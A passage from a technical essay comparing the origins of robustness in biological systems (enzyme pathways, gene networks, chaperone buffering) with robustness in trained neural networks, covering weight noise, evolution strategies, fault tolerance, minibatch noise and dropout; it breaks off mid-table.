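where *e*ᵢ is the enzyme's activity, and *S*ᵢ₋₁ and *S*ᵢ are the concentrations of the substances before and after it. Once the concentrations have settled, material passes every enzyme at the same rate *J*, so each difference in concentration equals *J*/*e*ᵢ. Adding up these differences along the chain gives

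*J* = (*S*₀ − *S*ₙ) / (1/*e*₁ + 1/*e*₂ + … + 1/*e*ₙ).

Suppose the concentrations at the two ends of the chain stay constant and every enzyme has an activity of 1. In a chain of two, halving one enzyme's activity raises the sum in the denominator from 2 to 3, so the flux falls by 33%. In a chain of twenty, the sum rises from 20 to 21 and the flux falls by only 4.8%. The weakened enzyme's substrate accumulates and drives the reaction harder. In the longer chain, the difference in concentration across that enzyme almost doubles, which nearly makes up for the halved activity.

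An enzyme's share of control over the flux is its 1/*e*ᵢ divided by the sum of 1/*e*ᵢ for all the enzymes in the pathway. The shares add up to 1, so in a chain of twenty enzymes they average 0.05. At that share, a 1% drop in an enzyme's activity lowers the flux by about 0.05%. Kacser and Burns concluded that a typical enzyme in a long pathway has little influence on the flux, and that an organism with one nonfunctional copy of a gene should therefore look normal.

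The argument covers the loss of one of a gene's two copies, but not the loss of both. If any *e*ᵢ falls to zero, the flux stops, however long the chain is. Tolerating a complete loss requires parts that work in parallel, such as alternative metabolic routes or the many units of a wide artificial network.

Even for halved enzymes, the result depends on how evenly the enzymes share control. If one enzyme in the chain of twenty has a twentieth of the activity of the others, the sum is 19 + 20 = 39. Halving that enzyme raises the sum to 59, which cuts the flux by 34%. For this enzyme, the chain of twenty is no more robust than the chain of two.

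Critics also pointed out that real pathways can violate the formula's assumptions. An enzyme already working at its maximum speed cannot go faster when the substance in front of it accumulates, so halving the amount of enzyme can halve the flux. Feedback loops can also make the flux sensitive to the amount of an enzyme. The shares of control describe the effects of tiny changes, but a dead gene copy causes a large one. In the chain of two, each enzyme's share is 0.5, which predicts that halving one enzyme would reduce the flux by 25%, but the actual reduction is 33%.

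The levelling-off can also evolve, because enzyme activities are heritable. In the chain with one slow enzyme, doubling that enzyme's activity raises the flux by 34%, while doubling any other enzyme's raises it by 1.3%. Selection for more flux will therefore act mostly on the slow enzyme. Halving its activity reduces the flux by 34% before the doubling but by only 26% afterwards, so the pathway has become more robust even though selection favoured only higher flux. This is still an intrinsic origin as de Visser and colleagues define it, but the robustness depends on the pathway's history and does not follow from biochemistry alone.

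### Gene networks selected only for working

Gene networks may also be robust as soon as they work. Von Dassow and colleagues (2000) simulated the segment polarity network, a set of fruit-fly genes that sets up the pattern within each body segment. Meir and colleagues (2002) studied the neurogenic network, which helps determine which cells become nerve cells. De Visser and colleagues report that even the simplest working models of these networks were robust, although nobody had selected them for robustness.

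Later simulations by von Dassow, unpublished when de Visser and colleagues described them, weakened this conclusion by showing that the final networks could have evolved from simpler, less robust ones. If they did, the flies' ancestors may have reached the plateau at a narrow part, and selection could then have moved them to a wider one. A wide plateau also means only that the network tolerates changes in quantities such as concentrations. It may still fail if it loses a whole gene.

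Andreas Wagner's 1996 model made it possible to simulate the evolution of such networks. A matrix *W* lists how strongly each gene activates or represses each of the others. In the version that Rünneburger and Le Rouzic used, the activities of the genes at one step of development, *S*ₜ, determine those at the next:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*WS*ₜ),

where *f* is an S-shaped curve that keeps every activity between 0 and 1. Some networks settle into a steady state, while others cycle forever. For example, suppose that two genes each copy the other's previous state. If both start off, they stay off, but if only one starts on, they swap states at every step.

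Simulations with this model showed that networks become less sensitive to mutation when selection favours a particular final pattern of activity. Siegal and Bergman (2002) found that robustness to mutation still increased when networks only had to settle into a stable pattern, whichever one it was.

De Visser and colleagues call this robustness intrinsic because it follows from how the network reaches a steady state, not from protection against environmental disturbance. The model has no changing environment and no random noise, so a network with the same genes and starting state always follows the same path. Selection for "developmental stability" here means only selection for networks that reach a steady state. The robustness would be congruent if it were a by-product of selection for resistance to environmental disturbance.

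A single gene with a simpler rule shows why settling and robustness can go together. Let its activity follow

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *ax*ₜ + *b*,

with *a* between 0 and 1. The activity settles at *b*/(1 − *a*), and its distance from that value shrinks by a factor of *a* at each step. If a mutation raises *b* by 0.01, the final activity rises by 0.02 when *a* is 0.5, but by 0.10 when *a* is 0.9. The second gene is five times as sensitive to the mutation, and it also settles more slowly. After twelve steps it still has 28% of its original distance to go, compared with 0.02% for the first. Selection against networks that are still changing after a limited time would remove the second gene, and the more sensitive network would disappear with it.

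Rünneburger and Le Rouzic repeated this kind of experiment with populations of 5,000 networks, each with six genes, over 10,000 generations. Networks selected only for stability became highly robust by drifting toward low activity. When two of the genes also had to reach half their maximum activity, average robustness fell. A mutation typically changed the activity of those two genes by 0.08, compared with 0.004 for the other four.

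How robust the genes became depended largely on the target. When one gene had to be fully off and another fully on, those two and the four genes without targets all became very robust. The S-shaped curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so a change in regulation has little effect at the ends, much like a change in enzyme activity on the level part of Wright's curve.

These simulations also contradict a simple version of the intrinsic explanation, in which robustness increases as a trait improves. The two genes approached their halfway target within a few hundred generations, and the network became less robust as they did. Robustness arose easily with some functions but not with others.

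The simulations do not rule out direct selection either. Mutants that fail to settle leave almost no offspring, so lineages that produce fewer of them should spread, as they do on a neutral network. Rünneburger and Le Rouzic found that more frequent and larger mutations led to more robustness, which suggests that this happened in their populations. Showing that the robustness is not congruent therefore does not establish how much of it is intrinsic and how much is adaptive.

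### Random systems that perform the same function

To test whether robustness comes with the function itself, researchers compare the evolved system with random systems that perform the same function, as the microRNA studies did with artificial hairpins. If the evolved system is more robust than the random ones, the extra robustness must come from something in its history.

Metabolism suits this test because researchers can calculate from a list of reactions whether a cell could grow. *Evolutionary adaptations to new environments generally reverse plastic phenotypic changes* describes 500 random networks that researchers made from a model of *E. coli* by swapping its reactions for others drawn at random from a database of known reactions. The network had to remain able to grow on glucose after every swap, so the resulting networks share this ability but contain different reactions. Swapping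 reactions one for one also keeps their number constant, which matters because a network with more reactions has more possible ways around a missing one.

Comparisons of this kind have produced different results for *E. coli*. Matias Rodrigues and Wagner found its robustness typical of networks with the same abilities. *Genotype networks in metabolic reaction spaces* later found *E. coli* significantly more robust than random networks in all three environments tested. On glucose, *E. coli* had 212 essential reactions, against an average of 237 in the random networks. The difference remained when the random networks had to grow fast and when the researchers varied the proportions of the substances a cell needs for growth by up to 20%.

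The later paper notes that the earlier work let the number of reactions vary modestly during sampling. It also gives reasons for caution about its own result. The gap of 25 reactions was statistically significant because the random networks differed so little from one another, but *E. coli* had only about 11% fewer essential reactions than their average. Corrections to the list of *E. coli*'s reactions could shrink the gap. Even if the gap is real, most of the robustness is already present in random networks that can grow on glucose, as it was in the simulated RNA molecules of van Nimwegen and colleagues.

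Ho and Zhang (2016), in *Adaptive Genetic Robustness of Escherichia coli Metabolic Fluxes*, examined how well the fluxes through *E. coli*'s reactions withstand mutations. A flux can change greatly without stopping growth, so this is a finer measure than a count of essential reactions. They considered all three origins and concluded that the robustness was adaptive. Their result and the count of essential reactions both suggest that *E. coli* has some robustness beyond what its function requires, but neither implies that selection produced most of it.

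How much of the excess counts as adaptive depends on what "the same function" includes. The 500 random networks matched *E. coli* in growing on glucose, but few matched its ability to grow in other environments. Only 20 of the new environments to which the *E. coli* model could adapt were also accessible to at least 20 of the random networks. Some of *E. coli*'s spare reactions may therefore be due to other environments, as in Soyer and Pfeiffer's simulated networks. An excess over random networks rules out a purely intrinsic origin, but showing that the excess is adaptive also requires controlling for the ability to grow in those other environments.

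Simulated gene networks allow a closer match, because researchers can sample random networks with exactly the same fitness as evolved ones. *Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype* measured the robustness of each network by deleting its connections one at a time:

*r* = (1/*K*) Σ *f*ᵢ′,

where *K* is the number of connections and *f*ᵢ′ is the fitness after the loss of connection *i*. In highly fit networks, most deletions had almost no effect and a minority reduced fitness nearly to zero. If a network with a fitness of 0.9 has 50 connections and 10 of them are essential, for example, *r* is about 0.9 × 40/50 = 0.72.

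Fitter networks have a higher *r* because they have more fitness to keep, so the researchers compared evolved and random networks only at equal fitness. Up to a fitness of about 0.5, the two were equally robust. Above that, the evolved networks were more robust. Robustness can therefore come with the function itself while a system works moderately well, and evolution can add more as the system nears its best performance.

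Evidence about a network's structure cannot replace this comparison. In *Metabolic robustness is an emergent property of hierarchical network organization in yeast*, Alam (2026) disturbed more than 300 metabolites, the substances that metabolism makes and uses. The responses showed a stable central core surrounded by reactions that could change their routes. This organisation helps explain how yeast keeps working, but it could be common to all working metabolisms or have evolved for its stability. Alam suggests it reflects an evolutionary balance between stability and adaptability, so "emergent" in the title does not mean selection played no part.

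### Canalization in Boolean gene networks

The same difficulty arises with the rules by which genes control one another. Kadelka (2026), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, reviews models in which every gene is either on (1) or off (0). A rule is canalizing if one value of one input determines the output regardless of the other inputs. Take a gene that follows the rule

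output = *x*₁ OR (*x*₂ AND *x*₃).

If *x*₁ is on, the gene is on, whatever the states of *x*₂ and *x*₃. If *x*₁ is off, the gene is off whenever either of the other two is off. The rule is also nested canalizing, because each input can determine the outcome when the earlier ones have not.

Under such rules, many disturbances leave the output unchanged. If all eight combinations of inputs are equally common, flipping a randomly chosen input changes the output of this rule 42% of the time. Under a rule that turns the gene on when an odd number of inputs are on, every flip changes the output. The first rule protects against some losses better than others. Deleting gene *x*₂, which holds it permanently at 0, changes the output in one of the eight combinations, while deleting *x*₁ changes it in three.

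In 122 models that experts built from experimental data, almost all the rules were canalizing, and many were nested canalizing. Random rules with several inputs rarely are. Networks with canalizing rules are also more stable than networks with the same connections but random rules, in that they are more likely to end up in the same final state if one gene flips.

This comparison shows that canalizing rules stabilise a network, but not why organisms have them. Replacing the rules at random keeps the connections but usually destroys the network's function, so the random networks may be fragile because they do not work. A stronger test would keep the final states that matter to the organism and vary the rules that produce them.

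The models may also exaggerate how common canalization is. Kadelka notes that some researchers assume nested canalizing rules when they infer a network from limited data, and that models with interesting properties may be more likely to be published. Several features also occur together. For instance, networks with canalizing rules tend to have genes that are mostly on or mostly off, so selection for one feature would bring the other with it.

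Researchers can sometimes separate such features by varying one while holding the others constant. For example, simple equations approximate the behaviour of biological networks surprisingly well, and the abundance of canalizing rules in those networks accounts for almost all of this. The ease of approximation is therefore probably a by-product of canalization rather than a separate design principle.

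Kadelka gives three possible reasons for canalization itself. Selection may have favoured robust organisms, or it may have favoured hidden variation that helps populations adapt later. The chemistry of gene regulation may also produce canalizing rules automatically, for example because several molecules must bind together before a gene responds. Only this third reason is an intrinsic explanation. The first combines the adaptive and congruent explanations, since it covers protection against both mutations and the environment. Kadelka considers the three compatible and calls for evolutionary simulations and experiments to distinguish them.

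### Robustness first, dependence later

Even a buffer that an organism now needs may have arisen for another reason. A buffer hides defects in the parts it protects, so selection removes them less efficiently. The parts can then decay until the organism cannot do without the buffer. Steven Frank described this process in 2007, and again in 2023, as the paradox of robustness, because better protection of the whole leads to worse parts.

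This can happen because selection does not reliably remove mutations whose harm is below a threshold, which is 1/10,000 (0.01%) in a population of 10,000. Selection usually removes a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1%, ten times the threshold. But if a buffer that arose as a by-product hides 95% of the harm, the mutation lowers fitness by only 0.005%, half the threshold, and can spread by chance.

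If twenty such mutations become established, the organism loses about 0.1% of its fitness while the buffer works, and would lose about 2% without it. These mutations were not there when the buffer arose, and accumulated because of it. A researcher who deletes the buffer today will find that it prevents substantial harm from mutations, but this does not show that selection favoured it for that reason.

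From then on, selection maintains the buffer because it protects, so the reason a buffer persists can differ from the reason it first spread. Selection can also speed up the decay if a part that takes fewer resources to make but is less reliable works well enough under protection. Michael Lynch similarly argued in 2012 that a new layer of protection in a cell may improve performance at first, but the layers beneath it can then deteriorate until the cell performs little better than before, with more parts to maintain.

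Chaperones provide some evidence for the first step. Tawfeeq and colleagues report that proteins that need the chaperone GroEL to fold have accumulated more amino acid changes, relative to silent changes in their DNA, than proteins that fold without it. This would be expected if GroEL hides the effects of harmful changes. The direction of cause is less certain, because proteins that changed quickly for other reasons may have come to need GroEL afterwards.

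Experiments show more directly how a cell can come to depend on a buffer. The extra GroEL that restored fitness to mutated bacteria did not help their unmutated ancestors, so the added protection became useful only after the mutations. In *Mycobacterium smegmatis*, a relative of the tuberculosis bacterium, a mutation in the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA makes cells resistant to the antibiotic rifampin. The mutants grew poorly without DnaJ, a protein that works with the chaperone DnaK. The chaperone system apparently stabilises the altered enzyme, so a single mutation can make a cell both resistant to the drug and newly dependent on the chaperone system.

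Useful abilities can also appear before selection has acted on them. Barve and Wagner (2013), in *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, found that a metabolic network with one adaptation typically has several other potentially useful abilities. If an organism moved to an environment where one of these abilities mattered, the ability would look like an adaptation to that environment, even though the organism already had it. Biologists call a trait an exaptation if it arose for one reason, or for none, and later took on a new use. Barve and Wagner conclude that more metabolic traits may have non-adaptive origins than biologists usually assume.

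## What would count as selection for robustness in gradient descent

Natural selection requires a population whose members differ, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of offspring. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts a single list of parameters, so robust networks don't leave more copies than fragile ones. "Selection for robustness" therefore has no literal meaning in gradient descent, and applying the three origins of robustness to a network requires a substitute for selection.

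In gradient descent, the loss is the closest substitute for fitness, because it determines which way each update moves the parameters. Suppose a language model still works after losing an attention head. This robustness has an adaptive origin if training sometimes computed the loss with heads missing, because parameters that limited the damage then gave a lower loss. It has a congruent origin if training included a different perturbation, such as random noise in the parameters, and the parameters that kept the loss low under that perturbation also keep it low when a head is missing. It has an intrinsic origin if it appears after training that included neither missing heads nor another such perturbation.

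This mapping between networks and organisms is only an analogy, and one difference is timing. On a neutral network, a robust genotype spreads even though it reproduces no faster than others, because more of its offspring survive mutation. An update to a neural network depends only on the loss at that step. In a constructed example from Gong and colleagues, the gradient for a dormant backup is zero while the primary heads work, so training the intact network does not strengthen the backup.

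### Small noise in the parameters

Suppose that training adds a small random number εᵢ to each parameter before it computes the loss. The numbers are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². For small noise,

*L*(θ + ε) ≈ *L*(θ) + Σ εᵢ*g*ᵢ + ½ Σ εᵢεⱼ*H*ᵢⱼ,

where *g*ᵢ is the slope of the loss in parameter *i*. *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives whose entry *H*ᵢⱼ gives the rate at which the slope in parameter *i* changes as parameter *j* changes. Averaging over the noise cancels the slope terms, because each εᵢ is positive as often as negative. It also cancels every Hessian term that combines two different parameters. What remains is

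average loss ≈ *L*(θ) + ½σ² tr(*H*),

where the trace, tr(*H*), is the sum of the diagonal entries *H*ᵢᵢ. It measures how sharply the loss curves along the individual parameters. If two settings have the same loss without noise, training with noise favours the flatter one.

A network that multiplies its input by one weight, *a*, and then by another, *b*, shows the effect. If the correct output for an input of 1 is 1, the loss is (*ab* − 1)². The loss is zero when both weights are 1, or when *a* is 4 and *b* is 0.25. At any zero-loss solution, the trace of the Hessian is 2(*a*² + *b*²), which is 4 for the first pair and about 32 for the second. Adding independent noise with σ = 0.1 to each weight therefore raises the average loss by about 0.02 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second.

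The flatter solution is eight times less sensitive to noise but no more robust to a deletion. In both solutions, setting either weight to zero makes the output zero and the loss 1. The trace misses this because it describes the loss close to the current parameters, and a deletion moves a weight all the way to zero. The two weights also work in series, like enzymes in a chain, so neither can replace the other.

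Now suppose the weights work in parallel and the loss is (*a* + *b* − 1)². The trace is 4 at every solution, so noise of a fixed size favours none of them. But if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, deleting one weight at random raises the loss by 0.5 on average, and if both are 0.5, it raises the loss by 0.25. Training that deleted weights at random would therefore favour the even split.

The result changes if the noise is proportional to each weight's size. Such noise adds ½σ² Σ θᵢ²*H*ᵢᵢ to the average loss, with σ now measured relative to the weight. The quantity ½θᵢ²*H*ᵢᵢ is also a standard estimate of the harm from deleting weight *i* once the network has reached a minimum. Proportional noise therefore penalises the total estimated harm from deleting single weights, and favours the even split. The estimate is less reliable for large changes to the network, such as removing a whole attention head,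 which deletes many weights at once.

Some training methods favour flat solutions even though nobody added noise for that purpose. Zeroth-order methods estimate the slope by comparing the loss at perturbed parameter settings, without computing derivatives. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, showed that the standard method, which compares two perturbed settings, favours solutions with a small Hessian trace.

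### Evolution strategies

The cleanest evidence that the place where training measures performance can affect robustness comes from evolution strategies. At each step, an evolution strategy makes *N* copies of the parameters, adds different noise to each copy and scores them all. In the version in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), the update is

θ ← θ + α · (1/*N*) Σ *Z*ᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is the noise in copy *i*, *Z*ᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average, and α is the step size. The parameters move toward noise that scored well and away from noise that scored badly.

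*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes parameter lists as genotypes, noise as mutation and the score as fitness. Unlike in natural selection, however, all the perturbed copies contribute to one update, and none has descendants of its own. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) contrasts this with the original method of 1965, which kept the better of one parent and one offspring. In the 2026 paper's three examples, two of them language models with 7 billion parameters, the perturbed copies performed worse than the unperturbed model for nearly all of training, yet the unperturbed model kept improving. Selecting superior offspring cannot explain that improvement, which is possible because the differences in score between copies indicate which direction is better, even when the copies are poor.

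Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, pointed out that an evolution strategy maximises the average score of the perturbed copies, whereas an ordinary gradient method maximises the score of a single setting. They first compared the two on simple landscapes with two parameters. One was a hill with a small hole at the top, where the score dropped to zero. With large noise (σ = 0.16), the evolution strategy settled in the middle of the hole, where the unperturbed parameters scored badly but most of the copies landed on the high ground around them. When they reduced only the noise, to σ = 0.002, the evolution strategy stopped at the edge of the hole, as the gradient method did.

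Lehman and colleagues then trained networks of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid robot walk. They trained one group with an evolution strategy with σ = 0.02 and a second with TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method that does not perturb the parameters at random. They trained the third with a genetic algorithm, which kept the best 5% of a population of 12,501 networks and mutated them to make the next generation. They took ten networks from each method, all with scores of about 6,000, and tested 1,000 noisy versions of each network. They defined robustness as the median score of the noisy versions divided by the score of the original.

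The networks from the evolution strategy were significantly more robust than those from either other method. By the criterion above, the extra robustness is adaptive, because training measured performance under the same noise as the test. The comparison with TRPO is not perfectly controlled, because the two methods also differ in how they explore and how much simulated experience they use. An evolution strategy with much smaller noise would have been a closer control on the walking task, as it was on the simple landscapes.

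The genetic algorithm produced the least robust networks of the three methods, although it was the only one with inheritance and differential reproduction. Its networks were less robust than TRPO's even when Lehman and colleagues gave them noise only about a ninth as large, matching the size of the mutations in training. Larger mutations had made the algorithm unstable. They note that robustness is often only a second-order effect in such algorithms and that high mutation rates can strengthen it, as in survival of the flattest. So training can favour robustness without a population, and using a population does not guarantee robustness.

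All these tests used small changes to every weight, and none removed a neuron. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used an evolution strategy to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters. To test removal, researchers could fine-tune two copies of one model to equal performance, one with an evolution strategy and one with gradient-based reinforcement learning, and then ablate the same attention heads in both. If the copy tuned with the evolution strategy lost less performance, the noise that the strategy adds to the parameters would have produced some robustness to component loss as a by-product.

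### Early tests of fault tolerance

Engineers studied the loss of network parts long before transformers, because they hoped to build neural networks in hardware that might fail. Many assumed that these networks would survive damage as brains do. Segee (1992), in *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, tested this assumption by training networks with 100 hidden neurons to reproduce a sine wave, then deleting one weight at a time.

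The networks were fragile. Segee measured root-mean-square error, which would have been 0.707 for a network that always output zero. Deleting the most important weight raised the error by 1.4 to 2.8, depending on the training method, so losing one weight could make a network less accurate than one that always output zero. Changing a weight by 10% raised the error only about a tenth as much as deleting it, so a test that used small changes would have made these networks look much more robust than they were.

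This fragility arises partly because large contributions can cancel each other. In the parallel example above, weights of 5 and −4 also sum to the correct answer of 1. Deleting the first raises the loss by 25 and deleting the second raises it by 16, compared with 0.25 for either weight in the even split. Ordinary training does not favor either solution, since both have zero loss while the network is intact.

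More training did not make networks more tolerant of deletions either. Segee's networks with evenly spread starting parameters were slightly more tolerant than those that started at random, but the difference shrank as training continued. Another architecture, in which each unit responds most strongly to inputs near its own centre, was much more tolerant after ordinary training. Neither architecture was trained with faults, so the difference between them is intrinsic.

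These results concern the worst possible deletion in small networks with one input and one output, but large language models can also have critical parts. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling three neurons, out of more than 1.1 billion, destroyed the abilities of a model with 72 billion parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude. The researchers had searched for critical neurons, so the result does not describe a typical loss, and a model with such neurons can still tolerate most other losses.

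Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, tested whether noise in the weights makes a network tolerate deletions. They used noise proportional to each weight, up to 40% of its size at the start, and reduced it to 1% as training converged. For an output *o* with target *t*, their expansion adds a penalty proportional to

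Δ² Σ *T*ᵢ² [(∂*o*/∂*T*ᵢ)² + (*o* − *t*) ∂²*o*/∂*T*ᵢ²],

where *T*ᵢ is a weight and Δ is the relative size of the noise. The bracket is the diagonal Hessian entry for half the squared error. Near the end of training *o* is close to *t*, so the second term almost disappears. The first term penalises networks whose output depends heavily on a few weights.

Researchers trained networks on two tasks, recognising eyes in small patches of photographs and identifying letters, with 35 networks for each of five noise levels. They kept the networks small to limit their natural redundancy. When they deleted weights at random, the networks trained with noise kept more of their accuracy. Besides improving fault tolerance, the noise raised accuracy on new faces from 68% without noise to 75% at the highest level.

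The robustness to deletion is congruent, because training included fluctuating weights but no missing ones. It is close to adaptive, though, since deleting a weight reduces it by 100% and training already included reductions of up to 40%. It matters that the noise was proportional to each weight, because noise of a fixed size, as in Lehman and colleagues' evolution strategy, has no direct connection with the harm from deletion and need not give the same result.

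### Training with failing neurons

Other early experiments made neurons fail during training, so that the loss measured the damage. Segee disabled randomly chosen neurons at each training example and re-enabled them afterwards. With 20 of the 100 neurons failing each time, the worst increase in error from deleting a single weight fell by at least a factor of ten, but the intact network became less accurate. Robustness that makes the intact system worse is hard to explain as a by-product of better performance. The same is true in an organism of a buffer that lowers fitness when nothing is damaged.

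In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, Judd and Munro trained networks to pass a symbol through a hidden layer and recover it at the other end, while hidden neurons randomly misfired by reversing the sign of their output. As the chance of misfiring increased up to nearly 50%, the hidden layer's patterns for different symbols moved further apart, so a few errors were less likely to turn one pattern into another. Training without misfiring separated the patterns less well.

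The patterns also matched the kind of failure. In one experiment, six hidden neurons formed two groups of three, and at most one neuron in each group misfired at a time. The network learned to represent four symbols as

000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111.

The majority in each group of three neurons is still correct if one neuron misfires, but wrong if two do. The network was therefore protected against the failures in its training, but not against every pair of failures. Biologists look for this kind of match between protection and past damage as evidence of direct selection, and here the experimenters controlled the damage.

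### The noise that training already contains

Training exposes a network to noise even if nobody adds any. Computing the loss on all the training data at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random sample, called a minibatch. Each sample gives a slightly different gradient, so the parameters wander around the path they would follow under the full gradient.

In the network with weights *a* and *b* in series, this wandering can lead to the flat solution. Doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves the output unchanged, so the full gradient does not favour any point along the line of solutions. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) shows that, with such symmetries, SGD moves to a point where the noise in different groups of parameters balances, wherever training started, whereas the endpoint of full gradient descent depends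 strongly on the start. Here, the noise in *a* is proportional to *b* and the noise in *b* is proportional to *a*, so they balance when the two weights are equally large. That is also the flattest solution, so SGD moves towards it as long as the examples conflict enough for some noise to remain. But deleting a weight is as harmful there as anywhere else on the line.

Minibatch noise can also create copies of a neuron. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, start from the fact that two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. Likewise, a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives zero updates and stays silent, provided its activation function gives zero for an input of zero. Chen and colleagues call such regions of parameter space invariant sets.

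Noise can pull parameters toward these sets because it becomes weaker near them. Imagine a weight that training multiplies by either 1.5 or 0.6 at each step, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the weight seems likely to grow. But one step of each kind multiplies it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 50 steps of each kind, only about 0.5% of the original weight remains. In the continuous version,

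dθ = μθ d*t* + ζθ d*B*,

where μ is the average growth rate, d*B* is random noise and ζ is its strength. The weight collapses to zero if μ < ζ²/2. Collapse can therefore happen even when μ is positive, which means that the full gradient is pushing the weight away from zero.

Chen and colleagues found large clusters of nearly identical neurons in two trained image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They counted neurons as identical if their weights differed by no more than about 10%, a strict standard when each neuron has so many weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts, but changing the minibatch size had a less regular effect.

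Deleting a silent neuron does no harm, for the same reason that deleting a gene the cell is not using does none. Identical neurons are a better candidate for redundancy. If ten of them contribute equally to a function, deleting one removes a tenth of their combined contribution, rather than all of it as when a single neuron performs the whole function. But the other nine do not increase their output, because neurons in the same layer do not receive each other's signals, so copies within a layer cannot by themselves produce the later response that defines self-repair.

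These copies also do not fit neatly into the three origins. Training included a perturbation other than neuron loss, minibatch noise, which suggests a congruent origin. But the noise moved the parameters toward the copies, sometimes against the full gradient, and not because the copies protected the network from it. A closer biological parallel would be a mutation process that often duplicates genes. Duplicates would then be common, and would protect against gene loss, even if selection had never favoured them.

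Later work extends the idea beyond plain SGD. *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (2025) summarises a 2024 result by Ziyin that weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training, can produce a similar bias toward sparse or symmetric solutions. In *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) argue that neurons merge suddenly in blocks instead of one at a time. They also give conditions under which the attraction should hold for Adam and AdamW, which adapt the step size for each parameter, and measured the condition for Adam in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic. This brings the theory closer to language models, but neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested whether the merged networks tolerate ablation better.

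### The natural dropout conjecture

McGrath and colleagues note that the hydra effect looks like a waste of parameters, because a model in normal use never loses an attention layer. They conjecture that it might instead help during training. If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, this acts as "natural dropout", and the performance of a network that can work without the component will drop less. They say the idea needs further research.

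The conjecture requires breaks to affect later updates, because an update does not favor weights that would survive a break that has not happened. The parallel network with the loss (*a* + *b* − 1)² shows one way this could occur. Suppose that *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and a bad update resets *a* to 0. The gradient is now the same for both weights, so both grow until each is 0.5. The network has recovered, and the two weights now share the job that one did alone. This robustness would be adaptive by the criterion above, because it developed while training computed the loss with a component broken.

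This example explains shared work more easily than self-repair. Neither weight responds when the other is removed, whereas a backup head contributes more after an earlier component is ablated. To learn that response, the backup head would have to be trained both with the earlier component working and with it broken. If the component stayed broken for long, the head could learn to contribute all the time, so the breaks would probably have to be frequent and short.

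Researchers could first check whether such breaks happen. They would save a model before and after many individual updates, then return one head at a time to its earlier parameters, leaving the rest of the model updated. If this lowered the loss by nearly as much as fully ablating that head would raise it, the update had broken the head. Minor damage to heads, even if frequent, would not be enough to select for robustness to losing one, because a model can tolerate small changes without tolerating deletion.

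Finding breaks would still not show that they cause self-repair. A stronger test would train two models from the same starting parameters on the same data and, in one model, undo every update that breaks a head. Undoing updates is a better way to prevent breaks than lowering the learning rate, which also changes how many neurons become identical. If breaks cause self-repair, the protected model should show less of it than the other once both reach the same loss.

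## Dropout as training under the loss of parts

Dropout resembles Segee's training with failing neurons, but engineers adopted it for a different reason. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) presented it in *Dropout* as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network fits accidental patterns in its training data and then does badly on new data. Even so, nearly every step of training with dropout computes the training loss with parts missing, so any resulting tolerance of losing those parts is adaptive.

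For each training example, dropout makes a new random selection of neurons, keeping each with probability *p* and setting the outputs of the others to zero. The example changes only the weights used in that thinned network. All the possible thinned networks share the same weights. A network with *n* neurons has 2ⁿ of them, so training reaches only a tiny fraction.

After training, every neuron stays in place. To keep the average signal the same, engineers usually divide the surviving outputs by *p* during training. A neuron's output *h* then becomes

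*h*′ = *hr*/*p*,

where *r* is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The average of *h*′ is still *h*, but its variance is *h*²(1 − *p*)/*p*.

### Units without fixed partners

In ordinary training, the gradient for each weight depends on what all the other units are doing, so one unit can end up correcting the mistakes of another. Srivastava and colleagues call this co-adaptation and argue that it works on the training data but fails on new data. With dropout, any given unit is often absent, so a unit that only corrects one other unit is of little use.

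They looked for this effect in two autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. Each had 256 hidden units and was trained on images of handwritten digits, and the two had similar errors on new images. Single units detected edges, strokes and spots in the network trained with dropout, but did not seem to detect anything meaningful in the one trained without it. This comparison does not show how well either network would work after losing units.

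The idea for dropout came partly from a theory of sexual reproduction by Livnat and colleagues (2010). Sexual reproduction breaks up sets of genes that work well together, which should lower fitness, yet most advanced organisms reproduce this way. The proposed explanation is that, over the long term, selection favours genes that work well with a random set of other genes. This agrees with the simulations in which recombination moved populations toward the robust regions of a neutral network. But recombination usually gives a gene different versions of its partners, while dropout removes partners altogether, so it is closer to knocking out a new random set of genes in every generation.

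### Why dropout favours copies

Suppose the correct output is 1, a single unit supplies it, and *p* is 0.5. During training the unit contributes 2 half the time and 0 the other half, so the average is right but the variance is 1. Now replace the unit with four copies that contribute 0.25 each and drop out independently. Each copy contributes 0.5 or 0, with a variance of 0.0625, and the four variances add up to 0.25. For squared error,

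average loss = (average output − target)² + variance.

The average loss is therefore 1 for the single unit and 0.25 for the four copies. Both give exactly the right answer when nothing is missing, so ordinary training would not favor one over the other.

Training can also reduce the variance by shrinking the output. If *k* copies supply a total of *s*, the average loss is (*s* − 1)² + *s*²/*k*, which is lowest when *s* = *k*/(*k* + 1):

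| Copies | Best total output | Average loss in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
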